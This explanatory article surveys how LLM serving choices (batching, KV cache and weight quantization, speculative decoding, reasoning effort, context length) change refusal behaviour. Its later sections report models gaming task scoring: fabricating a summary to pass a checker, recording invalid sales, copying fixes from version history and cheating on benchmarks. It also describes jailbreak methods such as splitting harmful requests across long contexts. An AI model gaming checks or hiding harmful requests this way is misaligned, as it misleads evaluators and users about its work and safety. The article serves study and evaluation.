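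In a long chain of reasoning, such a change can decide whether the final answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B at temperature zero in 12 setups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors and three batch sizes. The standard deviation of its score on the 30-problem 2024 AIME was 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Random sampling would typically cause a standard deviation of no more than about 9 points on an exam of this length, so temperature zero in BF16 was no steadier for this model. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason at length, varied by only 1.9 points.

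Thinking Machines Lab tested a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, by sending it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and letting each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true. Most of the differences must have arisen later, since 992 answers still agreed at this point.

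### The price of identical answers

To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. In the attention step, for example, fast software might split a cache of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 to use four cores, and into a different number of pieces at another load. The new code uses pieces of 256 tokens at every load, which gives three full pieces and one of 232. With this batch-invariant code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

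Batch-invariant code is slower because it doesn't arrange its calculations to suit each batch size. In a speed test with a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal code and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention step cut this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than with the normal code.

Less than a year later, both vLLM and its rival SGLang offered modes of this kind, and DeepSeek had built batch-invariant operations into the training software for its V4 model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the two engines' modes by checking whether a model's next-token scores matched to the last bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's normal mode matched in 177 of 296 comparisons across different batches, and its batch-invariant mode matched in all 296. On Gemma 3 4B, the batch-invariant mode matched in only 193 or 242, depending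 on which attention code it used. SGLang's deterministic mode also failed on some Gemma comparisons. Both engines had further mismatches when they split a long prompt differently or reused cached text.

An evaluator can't assume that a switch labelled "deterministic" works for every model, although a difference in the last bit may not change any words, and Qin and colleagues do not call every mismatch a bug. Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than either engine's normal mode.

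On a shared server, one customer's need for repeatable answers may slow down other customers' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower code that repeatability requires, and total output fell by 56%. Methods with less overhead are appearing. MarginGate recomputes only the tokens whose top two scores are close, which is about 19% of tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and about half for DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the normal fast code but controls the size and shape of the batches, and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods.

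An evaluator with a small test can also do all the arithmetic in 32 bits, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues recommend this for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. Otherwise, they advise sampling several times at a higher temperature and reporting the average with error bars.

### Does batching change refusals?

Unlike these experiments on repeatability, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured refusals, in four linked studies at temperature zero. The first used three models with 1 to 3 billion weights and produced 31,410 scored results, most of them for requests sent alone or in groups of up to 32. Kadadekar included ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions alongside the safety prompts to check whether batching changes refusals in particular or answers of every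 kind.

Batching appeared to affect safety more than capability, but most of that difference may have come from the scoring. The label changed on 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of capability results. A smaller repeat, on prompts chosen to be more sensitive, gave 1.68% and 0.42%. Software assigned these labels by looking for typical phrases, so it could label a refusal worded in a new way as compliance. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. This lowered the estimated safety rate to about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for capability. A weakness of this correction is that only one person read the answers.

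The second study extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 results. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so batching did not generally affect safety more. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not explain the differences. The best predictor was how often batching changed a model's text at all, with a correlation of 0.91, so an evaluator could screen models by comparing their outputs before scoring any refusals. Of the changes, 159 were from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. These counts rely on the same kind of phrase-matching software, without the manual check.

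Kadadekar next tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters, and found no measurable overall effect across 14,250 results. But the study could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 29 times the corrected rate from the first study, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Kadadekar could also confirm from the server logs that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 answers that changed, 28 moved in the unsafe direction. This is worth following up, but it contradicts the direction in the 15-model study, and the total combines several test conditions, so it may count the same unstable prompts more than once.

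In the final study, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 results whose labels had changed in the first study. He used vLLM's normal code and the same three small models, but a different graphics processor. This time 22 labels changed, all on safety prompts. None changed with batch-invariant code. The text itself changed in 25 cases with the normal code and in none with the batch-invariant code, so the result doesn't depend on the phrase-matching software. This is good evidence that the order of addition caused the changes in these cases.

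Kadadekar chose the 55 cases because they had changed before, so the 22 that changed again under the normal code can't be used to estimate how often batching changes refusals. The other 33 did not change again, and 7 of the 22 changed in the opposite direction from the first time. We would expect this if the model is close to a tie between refusing and answering these prompts, so that small rounding differences can decide the result. Neither this test nor the first study shows how a large model behaves when it runs across many processors.

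Kadadekar's 0.16% is about one-fiftieth of Larsen's 7.8% at temperature zero, but the two figures measure different things. Larsen counted any disagreement among five answers, used three labels and a judge that was sometimes inconsistent, and included many borderline copyright requests. Kadadekar compared a prompt's answers under different batch conditions and removed scoring errors by hand. The studies also tested different models. An evaluator who quotes either number needs to say how the study defined a change.

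### When a changed refusal matters

Most flips are random and have little effect on a refusal rate averaged over many requests. If 175 of Larsen's 876 requests each had a 50% chance of being refused and the rest never changed, the refusal rate would vary by only about 0.75 points from one run to the next, because changes in one direction largely cancel those in the other. At Kadadekar's corrected rate, batching would change one or two of the 876 answers.

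Noise is a bigger problem for someone who compares individual requests before and after an update. In Larsen's test, Llama 3.1 8B flipped on about 45 requests at temperature zero without any update. A developer who finds a dozen changed refusals after installing new software can't yet attribute them to the software. The developer can run the old version twice and count how many labels change without an update, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did with their two solitary runs. The direction of the changes also helps distinguish noise from an effect of the update. If ten independent labels change by chance, with either direction equally likely, the probability that all ten go the same way is about 0.2%.

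A rare failure deserves attention when the harm is serious and the number of attempts is large. The main concern is then how likely the model is to comply on each attempt, and batching seldom matters as much. Most chat services sample at a temperature above zero, and this random choice of tokens affects the answer far more than the tiny changes batching makes to token scores.

For the same reason, batch-invariant code helps find the cause of a change but does not make a model safer. If a model only slightly favors refusing over complying at temperature zero, the code makes it refuse that exact request every time on that setup, but changing one word could still make it comply. A test that reports only the repeatable refusal would hide how close the model was to complying, which flips between runs would have shown.

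In their comparison of engines, Pape and colleagues tried jailbreaks on DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and found that its vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points with the engine alone. Averaging more runs on one engine would make that engine's figure more precise, but it would not remove a consistent difference between engines. A fault can also look like random variation, as Anthropic's compiler bug did when it appeared and disappeared as the batch size changed.

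The serving stack's numerical precision can also cause this kind of lasting shift in refusals. In related experiments on the same software, Kadadekar found that quantization had a much larger effect than batching, and advised operators to test refusals at the precision they will use before testing the batch size.

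## Cache compression that removes refusals

An operator can quantize the KV cache as well as the weights. Storing the cached keys and values in fewer bits does not change the weights the developer released.

Compressing the cache can save a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers per token in its cache, which take up about 131 kilobytes at 16 bits. A conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 13 gigabytes, nearly as much as the weights. An 80-gigabyte graphics card has room for the weights and four such conversations, or about 19 if the cache uses 4 bits. The server also reads the cache from memory for each new token, so a smaller cache can make long answers faster.

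### How rounding loses detail

Quantization replaces each number with the nearest of a fixed set of levels. With *b* bits there are 2<sup>*b*</sup> levels. If they are evenly spaced between the smallest and largest numbers, the step between them is

$$s = \frac{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}{2^b-1}$$

A key is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. In most models, a few channels, called outliers, have a much wider range than the others. Suppose one channel runs from −15 to 15 and another from −0.5 to 0.5. If both share one 4-bit scale, its levels are 2 apart. When those levels fall on even numbers, every value in the narrow channel rounds to zero. With its own 4-bit scale, the narrow channel has levels about 0.07 apart and keeps most of its detail.

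Separate scales take up memory, so many systems compromise by sharing one scale among all the channels of a token or among groups of, say, 64 channels. Using more bits also helps. At 8 bits, the shared step in this example would be 0.12, which leaves the small channel about nine levels.

### Counting lost refusals

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested how this rounding affects refusals. They ran 1,894 prompts on eleven open-weight models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. The prompts included harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and instruction-following tests. The weights stayed at 16 bits, the temperature was zero, and in the main tests each token had one scale per layer for its key and one for its value. A separate model labelled each answer as a refusal or compliance. In a blind check of 200 answers, its labels matched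 human annotators' labels 94% of the time.

Their main measure is the share of the original refusals that become compliance when the cache has *b* bits:

$$\text{flip rate}_b = \frac{\text{requests refused at 16 bits but answered at } b \text{ bits}}{\text{requests refused at 16 bits}}$$

These are the results for seven of the models on the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench:

| Model | Refusal rate, 16 bits | Refusal rate, 4 bits | Flip rate, 4 bits | Flip rate, 3 bits | Flip rate, 2 bits |
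|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.0% | 10.0% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1% | 61.9% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.7% | 72.7% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 93.8% | 91.9% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 98.8% | 99.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

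At 8 bits, no model's flip rate was above 3.2%. Below 8 bits, models fail at different points. Qwen 2.5 7B fails at 6 bits and DeepSeek 7B at 3, while Gemma 2 9B keeps almost all its refusals until 2 bits, when it loses nearly all of them. An operator who found 4 bits safe for Gemma would be badly wrong to assume the same for Qwen.

The flip rate counts the requests a model stops refusing but not the ones it starts refusing, which makes the Mistral 7B result look worse than it is. With a 4-bit cache, the model stopped refusing 50 requests and started refusing 44 others, so its refusals fell only from 328 at 16 bits to 322. Mixtral's refusal rate did not change, despite a flip rate of 10.6%. For these two models, 4-bit caching mostly changed which requests they refused rather than how many. That is still a real effect, since an 8-bit cache flipped only 2.7% of Mistral's refusals, but it is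 very different from Qwen's fall from 99% to 10%.

### What perplexity misses

Engineers usually check a compressed model with perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. If the model gives probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

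Perplexity is averaged over a whole text, so it can hide a serious change in a few places. If the probability of the right token fell from 90% to 1% at one position in every thousand, perplexity would rise by less than half a percent. It can also miss a loss of refusals, because whether a model refuses often depends on its first few words, and the usual test material, encyclopedia articles, contains hardly any refusals.

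In Xu and colleagues' data, Yi 1.5 9B's refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 88.5% at 4 bits, while its perplexity rose only 3%. They call the loss of refusals "silent" because Mistral 7B's perplexity also rose only 3% at 4 bits, from 5.22 to 5.37. Yi is a better example because Mistral's overall refusal rate hardly changed.

Any operator who ran a quality check would have caught the largest collapses. Qwen 2.5 7B's perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803 at 6 bits and to about 45,000 at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the model also passed 17% of the instruction-following tests, down from 70%, and refused 97% of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 5%.

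Perplexity can also rise sharply with little loss of refusals. At 3 bits, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose almost fivefold, but the model kept more than 98% of its refusals. Perplexity is therefore a poor measure of refusals whether it rises or not, though these results don't show that a model often loses most of its refusals while its perplexity stays normal.

### An 8-bit cache in vLLM

Most of these experiments simulated a compressed cache by rounding the numbers and converting them straight back to 16 bits. To check the effect in real serving software, Xu and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 7B in vLLM with its two 8-bit floating-point cache formats, e4m3 and e5m2. With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99 of 100 harmful requests. It answered 7 of those 99 (7.1%) with e4m3 and 30 (30.3%) with e5m2.

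The e5m2 and e4m3 formats both use 8 bits but divide them differently between a number's scale and its digits. Between 1 and 2, e5m2 can represent only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, so rounding can change a number by up to about 11%. The e4m3 format has twice as many levels there, so its largest error is about half as big. Rounding to evenly spaced 8-bit levels flipped only 0.2% of this model's refusals in the simulation. Reproducing a safety result therefore requires knowing which 8-bit format the cache used.

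This is the most worrying result in the study because vLLM is widely used and its 8-bit cache is an ordinary option. Almost all the changes also went in one direction, with overall refusal rates of 93% and 69%. But the test covered only 100 prompts and one model, the most fragile of the eleven. Xu and colleagues do not report perplexity for these two formats, so it is unclear whether a quality check would have caught the problem.

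### Why refusals might be fragile

Xu and colleagues propose an explanation based on the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction in this space. Removing that direction stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Rounding adds noise in every direction, and if the refusal signal is weak compared with the rest, this noise can overwhelm it while barely affecting everything else.

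In symbols, let α be the average squared signal in the refusal directions divided by the average over all dimensions. If the noise is equal in all directions, the signal-to-noise ratios are related by

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{refusal}} = \alpha \cdot \text{SNR}_{\text{all}}$$

With α = 0.01, an overall signal-to-noise ratio of 100 would leave a ratio of only 1 for refusal. Xu and colleagues say refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the whole representation, but they did not measure α. They assumed values between 0.001 and 0.01 because these would fit the gap they saw between perplexity and refusals.

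There is better evidence that the damage is concentrated in certain layers. Xu and colleagues reduced the cache to 3 bits one layer at a time, with one scale for the whole layer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, compressing the first layer flipped 82.9% of refusals and compressing the last flipped 56.3%. Compressing any other layer flipped at most 1.6%. The damage was spread more evenly in Mistral 7B, where 11 of the 32 layers each flipped over 10% when compressed.

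In Qwen's first layer, giving each channel its own scale cut the flip rate from 82.9% to 21.4%. Rounding only the 5% of channels with the largest entries flipped 16.1% of refusals, while rounding a random 5% flipped none. At 4 bits, rounding only the keys flipped 92.2% of Qwen's refusals, while rounding only the values flipped 0.6%. Keys determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, so errors in them can stop it from drawing on the right parts of the request.

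These experiments show where rounding does harm, but they don't show that it harms refusal in particular. An error in Qwen's first layer affects every later layer, which is consistent with its very high perplexity. Xu and colleagues also measured the refusal direction in two models and found that the rounding error along it was 8.2 times as large in Qwen as in Mistral. But Qwen's total error was 4.5 times as large. About 5.7% of the total error was along the refusal direction in Qwen, compared with 3.1% in Mistral, so most of the difference comes from Qwen's larger error overall.

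### Finding the layers to protect

The repair needs no retraining. An operator first compresses one layer at a time and counts the lost refusals to find the most fragile layer. The operator then compresses that layer twice, once with a shared scale and once with a separate scale for each channel. If separate scales preserve most of the refusals, outlier channels had made the shared scale too coarse for channels with smaller values, and the operator gives each group of 64 channels its own scale. Otherwise, the operator keeps the fragile layers at 16 bits. Xu and colleagues say the diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

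For Gemma 2 9B at 2 bits, grouped scales cut the flip rate from 92.0% to 2.7%. For Qwen 2.5 7B at 4 bits, keeping the first two layers at 16 bits cut it from 90.3% to 1.9%. Those two layers take four times as much space as they would at 4 bits, so the cache grows by about 21%, though it is still far smaller than a 16-bit cache. Xu and colleagues report 7% extra memory, but that is the share of layers kept at 16 bits.

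The diagnosis is less reliable for models that lose only some of their refusals. Across random sets of 20 test prompts, the estimated benefit of separate scales for Mistral 7B ranged from 0% to 100%. Grouped scales only halved that model's flip rate, to 7.3%. An operator can skip the diagnosis and directly count refusals at the cache setting that customers will use.

Some servers shrink the cache by dropping tokens that score low on importance. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that one such method, SnapKV, raised the jailbreak success rate from 44.0% to 50.6% in one test and from 29.9% to 63.2% in another. Jailbreaks often wrap a harmful request in a long story, and if the story gets most of the model's attention, the server may drop the words that would have triggered a refusal.

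### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also saves time, but it should leave the output distribution unchanged. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. If the draft model gives a token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the server accepts the token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). If the server rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the large model than under the draft model.

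Suppose an answer can begin with "Sorry" or "Sure". The large model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the draft model gives them 40% and 60%. The draft model proposes "Sorry" 40% of the time, and the server always accepts it. It proposes "Sure" 60% of the time, and the server accepts one in six of those, which makes 10% of all answers. The server replaces the rejected "Sure" proposals, which make up the remaining 50%, with "Sorry". The final shares therefore match the large model's 90% and 10%. At temperature zero, the server keeps a proposed token only if it is the large model's first choice.

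*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether this holds for safety in practice. The main experiment compared three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models with and without speculative decoding in vLLM. With the standard acceptance rule, 90.7% of 2,859 answers were identical byte for byte. Rounding caused the differences in the rest, and only 10 of those changed a safety label. Speculative decoding did not change the refusal rate on AdvBench for any of the three pairs.

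An expansion added 48,072 samples. In its most demanding test, Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers, which cut the share of harmful requests it refused on its own from 93% to 2%. When paired with an unchanged large model, it produced the same 4,006 outputs as the original draft model did in that pairing. Switching the number format from FP16 to BF16 changed about half of the outputs, but no safety rate moved by more than 2.7 points.

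The count of 48,072 samples overstates the evidence. Half came from repeating the main tests with two random seeds, which should have no effect at temperature zero and had none. Another 4,006 came from a 70-billion-weight model that Kadadekar ran only with speculative decoding, so they have no comparison. The main experiment could not reliably detect differences in refusal rates smaller than about 7 to 8 points per model pair, so the identical texts are stronger evidence than the equal rates. Kadadekar tested only temperature zero, one version of vLLM and two model families, and left out newer methods that draft a tree of possible continuations.

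There is less evidence at higher temperatures. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) found no detectable difference in token frequencies at temperature 1 over 100 prompts, but it did not test refusals. It also found that, even without a draft model, processing five tokens together instead of one at a time shifted scores by up to about 0.1. This is the same rounding effect that batching causes.

The guarantee also depends on correct code. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) found that two batch implementations failed to reproduce the large model's normal output. *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (2026) describes a subtler fault, in which a component that tracks the text so far also counts draft tokens the server has rejected. A repetition penalty with this fault would penalise words that never appeared in the answer.

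Even correct speculative decoding reproduces the large model's choices, so it cannot undo damage to that model. Xu and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B to check drafts from a smaller Qwen model and compressed only the larger model's cache. At 3 bits, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 87.5% to zero. The server accepted slightly more draft tokens and ran at nearly the same speed, so an operator watching only those figures would have seen nothing wrong.

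### Rounding the weights

Quantizing the weights can also change refusals, but recent studies disagree about how much and in which direction. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six small models in different number formats, for 51 combinations in total. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round. The llama.cpp files with 5 or more bits changed refusal rates by less than 3 points.

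In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell by 68 points under GPTQ while its quality score rose by 8.5 points. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so the quality measure is doubtful. Losses were much smaller in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which found that AWQ and GPTQ lowered the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B by 2.6 and 4.6 points, not much more than the variation between runs, and slightly raised it for Gemma 7B.

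Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization shifted compliance with harmful requests in both directions. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 3B became more compliant, but only when Kaya forced it to begin its answer as if it were going to help. It then went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%.

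To find the cause, Kaya added random errors to the weights, equal in size to the real rounding error. These shifted the results up or down by a few points, but the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the shift, and changing its size changed the shift roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the specific pattern of rounding errors, which may be why studies of different formats disagree. At half the real error, Llama predicted text almost as well as before, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower. This is stronger evidence against relying on perplexity than the Mistral result, because the overall compliance rate changed.

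Kaya's results also support caution about flip rates, because even 8-bit weights changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts when Kaya forced the start of the answer, with no significant change in the overall rate. Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar could use measurements of the refusal direction to predict which quantized models would change their behaviour. This is a further reason to doubt that the direction alone explains the losses from cache compression.

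### Frontier models

Outsiders don't know whether cache compression affects refusals in the leading developers' models. The developers rarely disclose the precision of the KV cache, so it would have to be inferred from the models' answers. The largest model that Xu and colleagues tested, Qwen 2.5 72B, kept nearly all its AdvBench refusals at 4 bits and lost 98.4% of them at 2 bits. This suggests that larger models may tolerate moderate compression better, but the evidence is thin, since Mixtral is much larger than Llama 3.1 8B and had a higher flip rate at 4 bits.

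The eleven models also date from 2023 to early 2025, and none of them reasons at length before answering. Xu and colleagues added up to 8,192 tokens of unrelated text before the requests and found no consistent increase in lost refusals. Current models can handle contexts more than a hundred times as long, and compressing the cache saves the most memory at those lengths.

If a developer runs its safety tests on its production servers, the results would reflect any cache compression, even if the developer never published the cache format. If it tested with a 16-bit cache and later switched to a smaller one, the published refusal rates would describe a configuration that customers no longer use.

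## Reasoning effort and context length

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, without changing either model's weights. Users soon complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, explains the lower default and two other changes that made Claude Code worse that spring.

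At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, and the extra tokens used up customers' allowances. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort slightly reduced intelligence but greatly reduced delay on most tasks, so it looked like a good compromise.

Anthropic did not publish the scores, but a small average loss can be a large loss for users who work mostly on hard problems. Suppose a test has 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones. Both effort levels solve all the easy tasks, but high effort solves 8 of the hard ones and medium effort solves only 5. The overall score falls from 98% to 95%, while the success rate on hard tasks falls from 80% to 50%.

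Users could switch back to high effort with a single command. Anthropic announced the change inside the program, then added a startup notice and an effort selector, but most users stayed on the medium default. Claude Code sends the effort level with each request, and the API did not change, so a developer who called the same model directly at high effort would have noticed no difference. After the reversal, the default was extra high for the newer Opus 4.7 and high for all other models.

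### Reasoning lost after a break

Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for past edits and tool calls are available in later turns. Anthropic's servers also cache the processed conversation but delete the cache after a period of inactivity. If a user comes back after more than an hour, the servers have to process the whole conversation again. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to reduce this reprocessing. Claude Code would drop the older reasoning once, when the user returned, and then go back to keeping reasoning in the history.

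After a long break in a session, a bug kept dropping Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn until the session ended. If Claude reasoned ten more times after the break, it should have had all ten new blocks of reasoning to draw on, but it had only the latest. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning disappeared. Claude could still see its past actions, but less and less of the reasoning behind them. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

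The bug also made sessions require more computation, because deleting old reasoning on every turn changed the earlier text, so the servers could not reuse the cached copy. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The faulty code got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, an unusual condition to test. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. It later tested its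 automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

In the third change, on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt instructing Claude to write shorter messages. Anthropic removed it four days later, after broader tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. This cause differed in kind from the other two because the model was following a new instruction. The three changes reached different users at different times, so from outside they looked like one general, inconsistent decline.

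### Higher effort and more exploits

Anthropic's postmortem is about the quality of Claude's work, but reasoning effort can also affect whether a model behaves as its users intend. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied how often models exploit flaws in a task's scoring. They built eight settings in which a model can get a high score by doing something its users would not want.

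In one setting, the model has to complete several short tasks, each described in its own file, but one file is empty. The model can read the checking program, which tests only whether every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, the model can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, one of the tests is faulty, so the model's code can pass them all only by reproducing a wrong answer.

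Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran at both low and high effort, and all six exploited the flaws more often at high effort. The error bars overlapped for three of them, so the agreement across models is stronger evidence than the individual comparisons. If effort made no difference and the models' results were independent, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The results are not fully independent, though, because the models took the same eight tests and some share a developer.

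The pattern has many exceptions. Every model had at least one setting in which higher effort reduced exploits. With more effort, the two Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. Both Claude models had their highest exploit rates, or tied for their highest, with reasoning off, so comparing only that setting with high effort would have shown no increase in exploits.

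A larger effect appeared in a current model than in these older ones. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of repairs to real software. The original test environment includes each project's version history, where an agent can find the developers' fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort.

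Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. The model still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra high. Its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so part of its original score came from copying. Each task ran only once at each effort level, but the differences in how often the model looked for answers are too large to be due to chance. Whether this counts as misconduct is debatable, because programmers often read a project's history as part of their work. Either way, it is a problem for evaluators, because at high effort the test partly measures how well the model finds existing answers.

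Exploits are still common among current agents. *CheatBench* (September 2026) compared nine agents and found overall cheating rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. These differences come from different weights and are much larger than the effects of effort in most of the settings above. In four pairs of open models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, the version with further reasoning training exploited flaws 32% to 170% more often than the earlier version.

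### Harmful requests in scattered pieces

Higher effort had the opposite effect in a study of harmful requests, *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, first posted in February 2026). A language model split each of 100 requests from AdvBench into two, three or four pieces. Fu and colleagues then scattered the pieces at random through the text of books and asked the model under test to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. The question sounds harmless, so the model can recognise the harm only by putting the pieces together.

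In the main test, the added text was 0, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens long. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it got a 5, meaning that it fully carried out the harmful request. They then varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b:

| Effort | Safe answers, no added text | Safe answers, 64,000 tokens | Safe answers, average across lengths | Average reasoning tokens |
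|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 27.0% | about 50 |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 64.6% | 220 |
| High | 92% | 63% | 80.4% | 599 |

(The token count for low effort follows from the gain per token that Fu and colleagues report. The averages must include more than the three lengths of the main test, because 72% and 12% would bring any average of three to at least 28%.)

Going from medium to high effort gained one point without added text and 23 points at 64,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues suggest that at low effort the model may use most of its reasoning to put the request together and have little left to consider whether it should answer. Their results by type of request fit this explanation. At low effort, 31% of answers were safe when the request was in two pieces, compared with 21% when it was in four pieces and the model had to infer the link between them.

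Long text alone did not stop the model from recognising harm. When Fu and colleagues put the whole request in a single passage within 64,000 tokens of text, 98% of gpt-oss-120b's answers were safe at its default reasoning effort. When they split the request into pieces, it made little difference whether the pieces were near the start, middle or end of the text. The model evidently found the pieces but often failed to object to the harmful request they formed.

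A safe answer in this study is not necessarily a refusal. An answer that contains prohibited material but doesn't fully do what the request asked gets a 4 and counts as safe, and so does a confused answer. The percentages therefore make models look safer than they are. But this scoring makes the drop in safety with longer texts more convincing, because a model that failed to find the pieces in a long text would have looked safer.

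The exact rates depend heavily on the material. At 64,000 tokens, 68% to 71% of gpt-oss-120b's answers to 100 HarmBench requests were safe, compared with 37% to 44% for the original AdvBench requests. Surrounding the pieces with text on a related subject instead of unrelated books also raised the share of safe answers, by 32 percentage points at the longest length, possibly because the related text made the purpose of the request clearer. The comparison between effort levels is more reliable than any single rate, because only the effort changed.

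### Long contexts and plain requests

Context length can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request that is stated openly. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, with up to 200,000 random tokens added after the task description. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested.

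Both models mainly became worse at following the task in long contexts, so an evaluator who looked only at refusal rates would wrongly conclude that GPT-4.1 nano had become safer and Grok 4 Fast more dangerous. Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it could hardly have done any harm. GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of its new refusals.

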